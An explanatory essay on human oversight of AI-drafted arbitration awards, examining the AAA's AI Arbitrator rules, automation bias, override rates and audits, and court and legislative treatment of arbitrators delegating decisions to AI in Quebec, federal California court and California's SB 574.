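# Human-in-the-loop safeguards for automated adjudication: appointing, disclosing and auditing the human decision maker

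## What automated adjudication is and where a human can be placed in it

Automated adjudication is the use of software to draft, recommend or issue the decision on a dispute or claim. Some arbitral institutions, courts, public agencies and companies now use it, and many of them keep a person in the process, though that person's role varies widely.

An electrical subcontractor sends a general contractor a final invoice for $40,000. $31,000 is for work in the original contract, and $9,000 is for extra wiring that the contractor's site manager requested halfway through the job. The contractor pays nothing. It argues that the contract allows payment for extras only under a signed change order, that nobody signed one, and that some of the original wiring is defective. The subcontractor has an email in which the site manager told it to go ahead and promised the paperwork later, and an inspector's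 certificate passing the work. The contract sends disputes to arbitration, which is private adjudication that the parties have agreed to, ending in a decision that courts will enforce.

The subcontractor files a claim with the arbitral institution that the clause names, and the contractor files an answer. Both sides upload the contract, emails, photographs and certificate. Nobody testifies, because the sum is too small to justify a hearing. The institution appoints an arbitrator from its roster of approved arbitrators, and she reads the file and writes her decision, called the award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has an AI Arbitrator that drafts awards for a human arbitrator to revise and issue. The AAA estimates that a low-value case decided on documents usually takes 60 to 75 days to reach an award. *International Arbitration*, a note on the product by the law firm Akin Gump,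 gives the projected time with the software as 30 to 45 days.

Now suppose software reads the same uploads and produces a draft award. The draft gives the subcontractor $26,000, which is the $31,000 for the original work less $5,000 for defects. It gives nothing for the extras because no signed change order exists. It does not mention the site manager's email, and it bases the deduction for defects on the contractor's photographs without considering the certificate. Whether anyone notices these omissions depends on where the human is placed in the process.

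### Four places for the human

The arbitrator may decide the case herself and use the software as an aid. She reads the file, asks for a timeline or for every mention of a change order, and writes the award. She has no draft to accept, and she has a fair chance of finding the email on her own. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes software for urban planners that follows this design, with the human expert as the primary actor. Judges who use risk scores also make the final decision themselves, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such scores in bail, sentencing and parole. But a risk score is already a proposed answer to part of the question, unlike a search tool's results.

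In a different arrangement, the arbitrator reviews every draft. She is then a human reviewer in the strict sense, meaning that she must approve, change or reject the proposed decision before it binds anyone. She starts from the draft's figure of $26,000 and its reasons, and she may open only the exhibits it cites. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls this kind of review the strongest form of control and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

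The institution could instead let the software issue awards and have a human watch for exceptions, such as large sums or drafts in which the software reports low confidence. This saves the most labor on routine files, but it can fail to flag a case that needs review. If the software gave the email no weight, the email would not lower its confidence, so the invoice case would probably pass without review. Darapaneni and colleagues add that people who monitor a stream of alerts tire and start to miss things.

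Last, a human may hear only appeals. The advantage is that the subcontractor, unlike a reviewer, already knows about its own email and will see at once that the award ignores it. But the subcontractor must decide whether $14,000 is worth another fee and another month, and a claimant with less at stake, or without a lawyer, may well let the error stand.

Papers use the labels for these arrangements inconsistently. Darapaneni and colleagues use "human in the loop" for a person who approves each decision and "on the loop" for one who watches for exceptions. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* uses "human-in-the-loop" for software that works alone and escalates the hard cases, which is nearly the opposite. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), citing European Union guidelines of 2019, defines the same phrase as active involvement with real-time feedback. A promise of a human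 in the loop therefore means little until the company describes what the human does. A better test is what happens if the human does nothing. No award is issued if she must decide or approve, but the software's decision takes effect if she only watches for exceptions or waits for appeals.

Institutions can also combine the positions. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend choosing among them according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. They also describe an "over the loop" role, in which a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. That person never sees the electrician's invoice and learns of individual harm late.

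### Why courts rarely re-examine an award

In ordinary litigation, the losing side can usually appeal on questions of law. Arbitration mostly removes that appeal, so where the human is placed in the process matters a great deal.

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration*, makes written agreements to arbitrate enforceable and requires federal courts to confirm awards except on narrow grounds. If the contractor does not pay, and the clause provides for a court judgment on the award, the subcontractor has a year to apply for confirmation. The judgment has the same force as any other. A party that wants the award annulled (called vacatur in the United States and setting aside in most countries) must give notice of its motion within three months.

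The grounds for vacating an award concern how the arbitration was conducted. A court may vacate an award if it was obtained by corruption, fraud or undue means, if an arbitrator showed evident partiality, if she refused to hear material evidence or otherwise misbehaved in a way that prejudiced a party, or if she exceeded her powers or used them so imperfectly that no final award resulted. A separate section of the U.S. Code lets the court correct evident miscalculations and similar slips. A judge can therefore correct an award that subtracts $5,000 from $31,000 and arrives at $36,000, and can vacate an award if the arbitrator secretly owns a share of the contractor's business. But if the arbitrator misreads the change-order clause, the subcontractor is generally stuck with her reading. The overlooked email is a harder case, but an arbitrator who accepted a document into the file and then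 failed to notice it has arguably not refused to hear it.

Parties cannot easily avoid this by contract. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant, Mattel, had agreed that the trial court should overturn any award resting on an erroneous conclusion of law. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel after finding that an Oregon drinking-water statute was not an environmental law under the lease. The trial court disagreed and vacated the award. The Supreme Court held that parties who use the Act's expedited procedure are limited to the Act's grounds for review, which do not include legal error. Justice Souter relied mainly on the text, but he also argued that full review on law and evidence would turn arbitration into a preliminary round before a slower court process. Justice Stevens, dissenting, replied that Congress had passed the Act to make courts honor arbitration agreements,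 and that the majority was refusing to honor one. The majority left open whether state law might allow closer review.

The main instrument for enforcing awards across borders is the New York Convention of 1958. According to UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, it obliges member states to enforce foreign awards in the same way as domestic ones and to hold parties to their agreements to arbitrate. The convention's website lists 172 parties to it under *Contracting States*. If the contractor kept its money in Australia, the subcontractor could seek to enforce the award there. An older page, *The New York Arbitration Convention*, gives an enforcement rate of almost 90 percent across more than 2,400 reported court decisions. That count leaves out losing parties who paid voluntarily, so the share of all awards that take effect is probably higher.

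If the arbitrator signs a software-written draft that is wrong about the facts or the law, there may be nobody after her with the power to correct it.

### Automation bias

The worry about the arbitrator who reviews drafts is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. The idea is much older than language models and came from aviation, where manufacturers and safety agencies had automated flight systems to reduce pilot error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka argued that automated aids also create new errors, of two types. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without verifying it or despite contradictory information.

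The draft award could lead an arbitrator to make either error. If she overlooks the site manager's email because the draft does not mention it, she makes an omission error. Adopting the $5,000 deduction despite the inspector's certificate in the file would be a commission error.

The same concern arose early in process control, the supervision of industrial plants from a control room, and Skitka included a nuclear power scenario alongside the simulated flights. It also arose in healthcare, as *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, notes. Researchers long treated a related problem, complacency, as a separate subject. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the two together and found that complacency arises when an operator's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An arbitrator who has her own hearings to run and a queue of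 drafts to approve faces similar competition for her attention.

The cockpit comparison has limits. Participants in Skitka's flight simulation missed more events with an automated aid than without one, but they knew that their gauges were always accurate and could settle any doubt by glancing at them. An arbitrator deciding whether an email can stand in for a signed change order has no such gauge and has to read the exhibits and think, which takes far more effort. The form of the output may make things worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation, especially one from a language model, reduces the effort a person puts into forming an alternative view. The argument concerns surgeons, but a draft award is the same kind of text.

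### Four safeguards

Adding a person to the process leaves most of the design undecided. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review on running machine-learning systems responsibly, still lists as open questions which cases should go to a human, who should review them, how to resolve disagreements and how to use the reviewers' feedback. Four safeguards address much of this, and each answers a question about the arbitrator in the invoice case.

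Appointment determines who the human decision maker is. She might be a construction lawyer whom both sides chose, or a contract worker whom the software's operator pays by the file. Under the U.S. Code, the parties' agreement sets the method of appointment, and a court steps in only if that method is missing or fails.

The human decision maker should disclose anything that might sway her. Traditionally, this means conflict disclosure, a statement of any interest or relationship that could raise doubts about her impartiality, such as past work for a contractor in the dispute. When software drafts the decision, the parties may also want to know whether she read the draft before the evidence.

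It is harder to establish whether she gets it right. The easiest statistic to collect is the override rate, the share of proposed decisions that the reviewer changes. An arbitrator who changes 4 drafts in 200 has an override rate of 2 percent, which could mean that the software is excellent or that she signs without reading. An outcome audit can distinguish the two. The institution gives an independent arbitrator the files from a sample of finished cases, without the drafts, and compares the results. However, the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this as a reason for studying risk scores instead, since a later arrest is a fairly clear benchmark for a prediction. Two competent arbitrators could disagree about the email but are much less likely to disagree that the draft overlooked the certificate, so an audit should be better at finding factual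 slips than errors of law. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also warn that a tool can outperform judges when tested alone and still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice. The audit therefore has to examine the signed award, not just the software's draft.

A feedback loop lets reviewers' corrections, parties' comments or appeal results change the software or the procedure. If the arbitrator restores the $9,000 and nobody records why, the subcontractor gets its money, but the software may ignore an email again in its next draft.

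How much each safeguard must do depends on what the human is for, and there are four main views on this. The institutional view is that it is enough for a qualified human to review the draft and sign the award. On the judicial view, the person whom the parties or the law appointed must decide the case and may not delegate that task to software. On the regulatory view, human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Critics doubt that an individual reviewer can reliably catch the machine's errors, and would rely instead on checks by the institution that runs the system or on tests of its results.

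## The institutional view: a human who reviews and signs is safeguard enough

The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit founded in 1926, opened its AI Arbitrator to users in November 2025. The association has defended the design in announcements, an FAQ and an essay. It has also published the rules, so outsiders can compare the defense with the procedure. Its defense is that the parties consent to the process, the system handles only a narrow class of disputes, the parties check the software's account of their case, and a human arbitrator is responsible for the award.

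### The AAA's argument

The AAA uses its AI Arbitrator only if both sides specifically agree to it, and an ordinary clause sending disputes to the AAA does not count as agreement. If either side refuses, a human arbitrator hears the case under the AAA's standard rules. Gitman, speaking for the AAA, said in Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases*, "No one can force you to do it." Parties to an arbitration can already choose an engineer over a lawyer as their decision maker, or give up a hearing, and it is not obvious why they should not also be able to choose a software draft checked by a human.

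The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also started with cases it considered easy to check. It accepted only two-party construction disputes decided on documents, so no arbitrator would have to judge a witness's credibility from a transcript. Its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), presents this narrow start as a way to test the system's accuracy and oversight before expanding. It also calls the parties "the first level of human oversight", because they review the software's understanding of their submissions before the arbitrator acts on it.

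The American Arbitration Association's June 2026 essay, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, calls the human arbitrator's role "central" and concedes that software lacks a human's legal judgment and professional responsibility. The arbitrator can revise anything in the draft, and no award exists until she signs. The essay adds that many disputes are expensive because parties spend so much time organizing records and framing issues, which software can help with. Akin Gump says cheaper arbitration may let people pursue claims they would otherwise drop or settle badly. The electrical subcontractor with $9,000 of unpaid extra wiring may realistically get no award unless software drafts it.

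### From filing to signed award

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) took effect on February 18, 2026. They amended the 2025 version, which had applied since the launch on November 3. The version in force when a party files governs the case.

In the invoice dispute, the subcontractor would file on the AAA's online platform with a brief overview of the dispute, the sum claimed and a copy of the arbitration clause. It would pay $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The contractor would then have 10 business days to agree to the process and file a short response. It could also bring a counterclaim for the allegedly defective wiring for another $2,500. If the contractor declined, the AAA would refund the subcontractor's payment and move the case to its standard rules.

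Under the November rules, the platform set the schedule for submissions once the respondent had answered or the deadline for answering had passed. Read literally, that wording could have subjected a contractor that never answered to a process it had not agreed to. The amended February rules start the schedule only after the respondent agrees. A contractor that agrees and then files nothing can still lose, because the case proceeds without its submission.

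Under rule R-2(c), the parties consent to the AI Arbitrator "mak[ing] a preliminary decision in the case", and to the human arbitrator then reviewing, revising as needed, validating and finalizing that decision and issuing the award. The words "revising as needed" are new. In November the parties consented to a human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the preliminary decision, which sounds closer to certification. The arbitrator's powers did not change, since rule R-8 let her rewrite the draft in both versions.

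Under Rule R-6, the subcontractor has 10 business days to upload its argument, exhibits and legal authority, the contractor has 10 to respond, and the subcontractor has 10 more to reply. The February rules also allow a contractor with a counterclaim to reply. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a bulletin of product updates, had announced this extra reply in January. Each side can extend each of its periods once, by five business days. The software and the arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in these submissions. A party that attached a document to its first filing must therefore select it again for its submission, a step that a small firm without a lawyer could easily overlook.

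Both sides can then comment, in the Parties' Feedback stage, on the software's summaries of their claims, evidence, exhibits and legal authority. The software next drafts an award with "brief reasoning", including any damages, attorney's fees and costs. The arbitrator, whom the software has selected from the AAA's roster subject to the parties' objections, can "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of the draft.

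The award is due five business days after the deadline for the feedback stage. In the November version, the five days could start earlier, when the parties finished commenting. The arbitrator now has a little more time when they finish early. The AAA may extend her deadline only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances".

After the award, either party has 10 business days to request corrections to clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot otherwise revisit her decision. Parties who want less risk can agree at the start that the award will be advisory only.

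### Who sees what

The rules describe one draft and one review, but the platform divides the work into more steps. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the software first summarizes each claim, exhibit and legal authority, and the parties can confirm or edit the summaries. It then summarizes the whole case, with a timeline, and the parties' comments on this summary go to the arbitrator. After that the parties see nothing until the end. The software summarizes the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews and edits those summaries. It then analyzes each issue, and drafts the award after the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.

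| Material | Parties | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of claims, exhibits and legal authority | Confirm or edit | Sees them |
| Case summary and timeline | Comment | Sees them with the comments |
| Analysis of key issues | Do not see it | Reviews it and gives feedback |
| Draft award | Do not see it | Approves, edits or rewrites it |
| Signed award | Receive it | Signs it |

This sequence is better than a single look at a finished draft. The arbitrator must respond to the analysis of each issue, which gives her a chance to correct the reasoning before the software turns it into a dollar figure. She also receives the parties' objections to the summary, which she would not have if she only opened a draft.

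The sequence also lets the parties correct the software's account of what they submitted, but gives them no chance to comment on the weight it gives their submissions. In the invoice case, if the software leaves the site manager's email out of the summary, the subcontractor will probably notice, because the email is its best evidence for the extra wiring. But suppose the summary describes the email accurately, and the later analysis treats it as irrelevant because nobody signed a change order. The subcontractor would have approved the summary and would learn of the problem from the signed award.

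An institution has reasons to keep a draft private. Showing it would invite another round of argument, add days to a process marketed as fast, and reveal which party was ahead before the human made any changes. Arbitrators do not ordinarily circulate drafts in traditional cases either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's note *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than typical AAA arbitration, because the parties see and correct a summary before the decision. That is a fair point about the facts of the case, but the parties learn no more about the reasoning than they would in a traditional arbitration, even though software wrote the first version of it.

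### Training data and claimed savings

The AAA trained the software on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). It refined the system with examples labeled by experts. Akin Gump reports that the AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and that construction lawyers and arbitrators from the AAA's construction panel gave feedback through repeated rounds of testing. In each case, the software analyzes only what the parties submit and does not draw on outside sources, according to the American Arbitration Association's February post on safeguards, *AI Arbitrator* (2026).

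Real awards carry the habits of the people who wrote them. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, a post on Georgetown Law's website, warns that software trained on awards that consistently favor certain clauses or industry practices may reproduce that preference. If most of the 1,500 awards enforced change-order clauses strictly, the software may give little weight to an email like the site manager's. The human arbitrator might not find this odd, because she comes from the same institution's roster as the people who wrote the training awards and may share their habits.

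The AAA reports 20 to 25 percent faster resolution and cost savings of 35 percent or more, but these figures predate the product's use. A one-page overview by the American Arbitration Association (2025) included them in early October 2025, and the AAA attributed them to "early testing" in a set of answers published three weeks before the launch. On its current product page, the AAA attributes the same figures to "early results from the AI Arbitrator", and elsewhere on the page it gives the cost savings as 35 to 45 percent. None of these pages gives a method, a number of cases or a description of the comparison group.

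The figures also fit poorly with the AAA's projection that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a reduction of 40 to 50 percent, about twice the advertised saving. The rules allow 45 business days, or nine weeks, with 10 business days for the response, 10 for each of three submissions and five for the award. That total excludes the feedback stage, whose length the rules do not set, and a counterclaim reply adds two weeks. A case can finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties file well before their deadlines, unless the AAA starts counting later than the filing date.

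The parties account for most of the time a case takes, and software cannot make a contractor find its photographs any faster. It can shorten only the work between the last submission and the award, when the arbitrator would otherwise be reading the file and writing her reasons.

### The record of use

The AI Arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, four months after its launch, according to Quinn Emanuel. The firm attributed this partly to the requirement that both parties agree to use it, either in their contract or after the dispute arises. This is plausible, because a contractor holding on to $40,000 has little reason to agree to a faster decision, and few existing contracts can have named a product that did not exist when the parties signed them.

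No public report of a first award appears to have followed. The American Arbitration Association now offers the AI Arbitrator for commercial as well as construction cases, but its product page gives no count of filings or awards. The association's technical *Release Notes* from July list a fault that sends parties duplicate emails after a final award is issued. The fault could have come from a live case or a test, so it does not show whether the AI Arbitrator has been used to issue a real award.

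The AAA planned to prove the system on a narrow class of disputes and then expand it. It has expanded the system without publishing any results from that class. Its assurances about accuracy may well be correct, since it has its own test results. But outsiders have no error rate, override rate or signed awards to compare with drafts, so they can so far judge the institutional view only on the rules and the software.

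Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA expects the tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, which would also weaken the argument from consent. A customer who clicks through terms naming the AI Arbitrator in advance has made a much weaker choice than two construction firms that pick the process after a dispute arises, even if the rules treat both as agreement. Gorer raises a related worry about a two-tier system in which large disputes get extensive human deliberation and small ones get the software.

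### What a reviewer could miss in five business days

A construction lawyer could read the contract, emails and certificate in a file like the electrician's in an afternoon and still have time to rewrite the award within the five business days. But the rules do not require her to open the exhibits. Rule R-8 has her review "the draft award". Her general duty to act diligently and in good faith presumably requires more, but the rules do not turn that duty into a step anyone could check, such as reading the submissions before seeing the software's analysis.

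The fee gives her a reason to be quick. Her pay comes out of the $2,500, which at an assumed $400 an hour would cover a little over six hours, before the AAA takes its share. The AAA also presents higher volume as a benefit to arbitrators, since more cases mean more appointments. With eight drafts due in the same week, she will probably concentrate on those that look wrong, and the one that takes no account of the site manager's email looks fine.

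She could miss several kinds of mistake this way. The easiest to catch is one visible in the draft, such as a sum that does not add up or a paragraph that contradicts another. She will catch an error about a document, such as the deduction that ignores the inspector's certificate, only if she opens the document. The hardest to catch is an argument missing from the draft. For example, the site manager may have waived the need for a signed change order by telling the subcontractor to go ahead. If the software never listed waiver as an issue, she has to think of it herself, and if the subcontractor never argued it, rule R-6 may stop her from considering it.

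The platform goes beyond the rules by requiring the arbitrator to give feedback on the key issues before she turns to the amounts. But the American Arbitration Association's July release notes describe two faults, both since fixed. One let arbitrators go on to the amounts without completing that feedback, and the other meant the software could determine the award from an incomplete analysis of the issues. The notes do not indicate that either fault affected a real case, but they show that an ordinary programming error can cause a required human step to fail even when every award is signed.

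Some faults were still unfixed in July. The page of case highlights could wrongly indicate that a claimant had submitted no position statement, and in some cases the analysis of key issues did not appear at all. The AAA asked affected users to contact it so that it could confirm the arbitrator had everything. An arbitrator who relied on the highlights instead of reading the original submissions might not know that the position statement existed. The platform also offers a chatbot that answers questions about the documents, but an arbitrator who uses it to check the draft is comparing one output of the software with another. One of the faults fixed in July had caused the chatbot to return the same answer for different documents.

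The subcontractor is the most likely to notice an error the arbitrator missed, since it knows its own evidence. But the award may contain only brief reasons, and from those the subcontractor cannot tell whether the arbitrator read the email and rejected it or never opened it. It also cannot see whether she changed the draft. The contractor benefits from the error, so it has no reason to point it out. The AAA is better placed, since its platform generates the draft and issues the signed award, but it could not tell from a low override rate alone whether she reads the files.

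After a Canadian court set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, the legal news service Law360 asked in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring signs like hallucinations, the invented facts or citations that language models sometimes produce. The AAA's restriction to the parties' own materials should make invented citations rarer. That would improve accuracy but also make unread drafts harder to detect, because invented citations are the sign that most often reveals them.

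### The AAA's reply

The AAA says that if the software gets a case wrong, the human arbitrator is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before she issues the award, which remains hers. It says it trains these arbitrators to review AI-generated analysis and evaluates the system for reliability and bias as it expands. It also has a governance committee that oversees the software's outputs.

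The reply is stronger than it may first appear, because the AI Arbitrator should be compared with a human arbitrator working alone. She can also overlook an email, and the loser has no better right to appeal her award than one that software drafted. Traditional arbitration gives the parties no chance to correct her understanding of the file before she decides. If the feedback stage prevents enough misreadings, the AI Arbitrator could make fewer errors overall than she would, even with a hurried reviewer. Nobody has published data showing whether it does.

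However, responsibility is a weaker safeguard than the reply suggests. It identifies who should have caught the error, but it does not give the arbitrator more time or a second source of information. The consequences for her are also slight. Rule R-12 protects her from liability and from having to testify, and the AAA can disqualify her for lack of diligence only if somebody discovers the lapse. Arbitrators have similar protection in traditional cases, but there an arbitrator who has not read the file will struggle to write a convincing award, so having to produce reasons forces her to do some reading. The software removes that pressure, and the rules do not replace it with anything comparable.

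Gorer worries that arbitrators could become reviewers of the software's outputs rather than independent adjudicators. The AAA's own rules could allow this. Under rule R-7 the arbitrator is there "to hear and decide the case", yet under R-2(c) the parties consent to a preliminary decision by software. The institution can fairly respond that the parties knowingly agreed to this, and Akin Gump thinks their agreement lowers the risk of a later claim that the arbitrator exceeded her powers. But the firm notes that a losing party could still resist enforcement abroad by arguing that the award was not "made by arbitrators", as the New York Convention requires, or that it offends the enforcing country's public policy. A court hearing that objection would have to consider how much of the decision the arbitrator made herself.

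## The judicial view: the appointed human must do the deciding

Suppose the arbitrator in the invoice case uses no software but is short of time. She gives the file to a colleague, who reads it, writes an award and returns it for her signature. Even if the colleague is the better construction lawyer and the award is correct, it is defective on the judicial view, because the two companies appointed her to decide the case and her colleague decided it.

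Lawyers call an arbitrator's mandate personal, and England's Arbitration Act 1996 states this rule expressly (Meliniotis, 2026, *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*). English courts are similarly strict with construction adjudicators, who give fast, temporarily binding decisions. An adjudicator may not even ask an old friend for an informal opinion on an issue in dispute without telling the parties and letting them comment.

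An arbitrator likewise owes the parties her own reasoning, and a signature under someone else's does not supply it.

### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

A Montreal court applied this rule to software in April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the ruling as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award.

*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case, concerned a claim for about CAD 1.2 million. Centre de Santé Osman houses adults in care under contract with a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec. It sought payment for the period before its first resident arrived, when it had declared places available but received nothing. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, which represents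 such homes, allowed 90 days for a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024.

The parties chose their arbitrator from a list of ten names attached to the agreement. In July 2025 he heard half a day of argument on whether the claim was too late, and in August he dismissed it because the notice had missed the deadline.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. The first was public order, meaning the fundamental legal principles that private parties cannot override. Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts that change a statutory limitation period, which is three years for a breach of contract. The applicants argued that the 90-day deadline did this. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument. A court may not re-examine the merits of an award, so even a mistake about a mandatory rule justifies annulment only if the result itself conflicts with fundamental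 principles. He also held that the deadline was a condition for bringing a claim, not a limitation period. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar 120-day notice clause against a building contractor.

The second ground succeeded. Article 646 of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court annul an award if the arbitration did not follow the applicable procedure. The health authority objected that the article does not list the use of AI. Sheehan agreed, but held that the article covers any serious breach that calls the integrity of the process into question, including breaches during the arbitrator's deliberations.

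He gave several reasons why the arbitrator must write the decision. Parties pick an arbitrator for her expertise and experience, and deliberations are secret so that the award reflects her opinion alone. Public confidence in arbitration also depends on her writing the decision. His most practical reason came from the Court of Appeal, which had observed that people who judge disputes often find that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it in writing.

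The arbitrator's own analysis cited five authorities: an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and the other four did not exist. The case numbers given for the three court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. The closest match for the arbitral award was a labor tribunal decision about a deadline in the Labor Code, which did not support the arbitrator's point about deadlines in contracts.

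The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities and that the false references met it. The authority also relied on Federal Court rulings about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Sheehan answered that the challenges in those cases had failed because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision.

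He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. The judgment mentions no admission by the arbitrator and no record of what he asked any program to do, so the finding rests on the footnotes. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because the arbitrator could have made up his mind after the hearing and then asked a chatbot for cases to support him. That would be careless, but the decision would still be his own.

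Sheehan also had to find that the breach mattered. He reasoned that a party could fairly believe that checking the citations would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. This is hard to reconcile with the first half of the judgment, which cites a genuine appellate decision that supports the award's result. An arbitrator who had looked for real authority might have found that decision and dismissed the claim anyway, although the judgment also mentions an arbitrator who had reached a different result on the same question. The annulment is easier to defend if the harm to Osman was losing a decision by the person it had helped choose, whatever that decision would have been.

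The court did not decide the claim itself. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

Sheehan stressed that neither using AI as a drafting tool nor citing a source wrongly automatically voids an award. The outcome might differ if the use was minimal or concerned a minor issue. Arbitrators may also use researchers, clerks and translators, as long as they remain responsible for the writing. *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, by the law firm BLG, summarizes the rule as permitting assistance but prohibiting delegation.

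That summary does not settle the case that matters most for the AAA, in which software writes the whole draft and the arbitrator checks it carefully. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Quebec award would have survived if the arbitrator had verified the authorities. On that reading, checking is enough, and the judicial view is close to the institutional one. But Sheehan also wrote that the arbitrator the parties chose must draft the decision without delegating it to third parties, and checking a draft would not meet that requirement. He did not have to choose between these two standards, because he found that this arbitrator had neither done the reasoning nor checked it.

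The ruling could matter outside Quebec because Article 646 closely resembles a ground in the New York Convention on which courts may refuse to enforce a foreign award. Wolters Kluwer notes that most courts applying that ground require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the outcome.

### The unanswered question in the United States

The closest American case ended without settling the question. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025), a customer of the online game store Steam, asked a federal court in California to vacate an award in favor of Valve, which runs the store. He had claimed that Valve's monopoly raised the prices he paid and that Valve had sold him a defective game. An AAA arbitrator had heard his case together with 22 others.

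LaPaglia objected to the joint hearing and to the exclusion of an expert report. He also claimed that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. The hearing had lasted 10 days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, a period that included Christmas and New Year, and on the day he was due to leave for the Galápagos. During a break in the hearing, he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. According to LaPaglia, the award also contained facts that nobody had put in evidence, such as one about horror content on the children's game platform Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or a machine had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that a machine probably had.

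Most of this evidence is weak. A chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph proves very little, and an arbitrator with a plane to catch could write a hasty award without using AI. The petition also states that the award never addressed the claim about the defective game, but a human arbitrator could have overlooked it. The unsourced facts are better evidence, though they could have come from the arbitrator's own memory or a web search.

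The legal argument was stronger. The contract promised a neutral arbitrator and a written decision with reasons, so LaPaglia argued that an arbitrator who let software decide had exceeded his powers under the Federal Arbitration Act. He compared the case to one in which a federal appeals court vacated an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel and nobody could tell whether he had influenced the award. LaPaglia also quoted an 1853 Virginia case against delegation, but Valve replied that the quotation does not appear in that case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traces it to an annotation printed after the case, which summarizes other rulings.

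The judge dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on delegation, because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for federal jurisdiction. A challenge to an award in the $40,000 invoice dispute would also fall below that threshold. Institutions are most likely to start by giving software small disputes, so state courts may end up settling much of the American law on delegation.

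Even false footnotes like those in Quebec might not persuade an American court to set aside an award. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough", since courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. Quebec courts cannot review the merits either, but Sheehan could use the footnotes because he treated them as evidence of who had done the reasoning. An American judge could do the same, but would then have to find that the delegation met one of the Federal Arbitration Act's narrow grounds, probably that the arbitrator exceeded her powers.

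### California's ban on delegation

California has since made the rule law. Senator Thomas Umberg's Senate Bill 574 passed the state Senate on January 29, 2026. The Assembly passed an amended version 75 to 0 on August 31, and the governor signed it on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the final text. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California bills signed in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk* calls it the first legislation of its kind in the country.

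The new section 1282.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure forbids arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. It also restricts their use of AI-generated information from outside the record unless they disclose it first. The section does not define delegation or specify what happens to an award made in breach of it.

Under the Senate's longer version, AI must not replace arbitrators' independent analysis of the facts, law and evidence, and arbitrators should avoid delegating to it any task that could influence a decision. They would also be responsible for the whole award, regardless of any AI assistance. Vedica Puri, a mediator and former judge, predicted that this version would make the AAA's AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California (Puri (2026), in *AI in ADR*). The Assembly's amendments removed all three provisions, as the successive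 digests in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) partly show.

The cuts probably help the AAA with the early steps of its process. A summary of exhibits could easily influence a decision, but preparing one is not obviously part of deciding. The analysis of each issue and the draft award are much harder to defend, since the draft includes a finding on who owes what. Because the sentence restrains only "an arbitrator", the AAA could argue that its arbitrator delegates nothing when the parties agreed, before her appointment, that software would make a preliminary decision. But the same rules appoint her to decide the case, and the words "any part" leave little room for a first decision by software.

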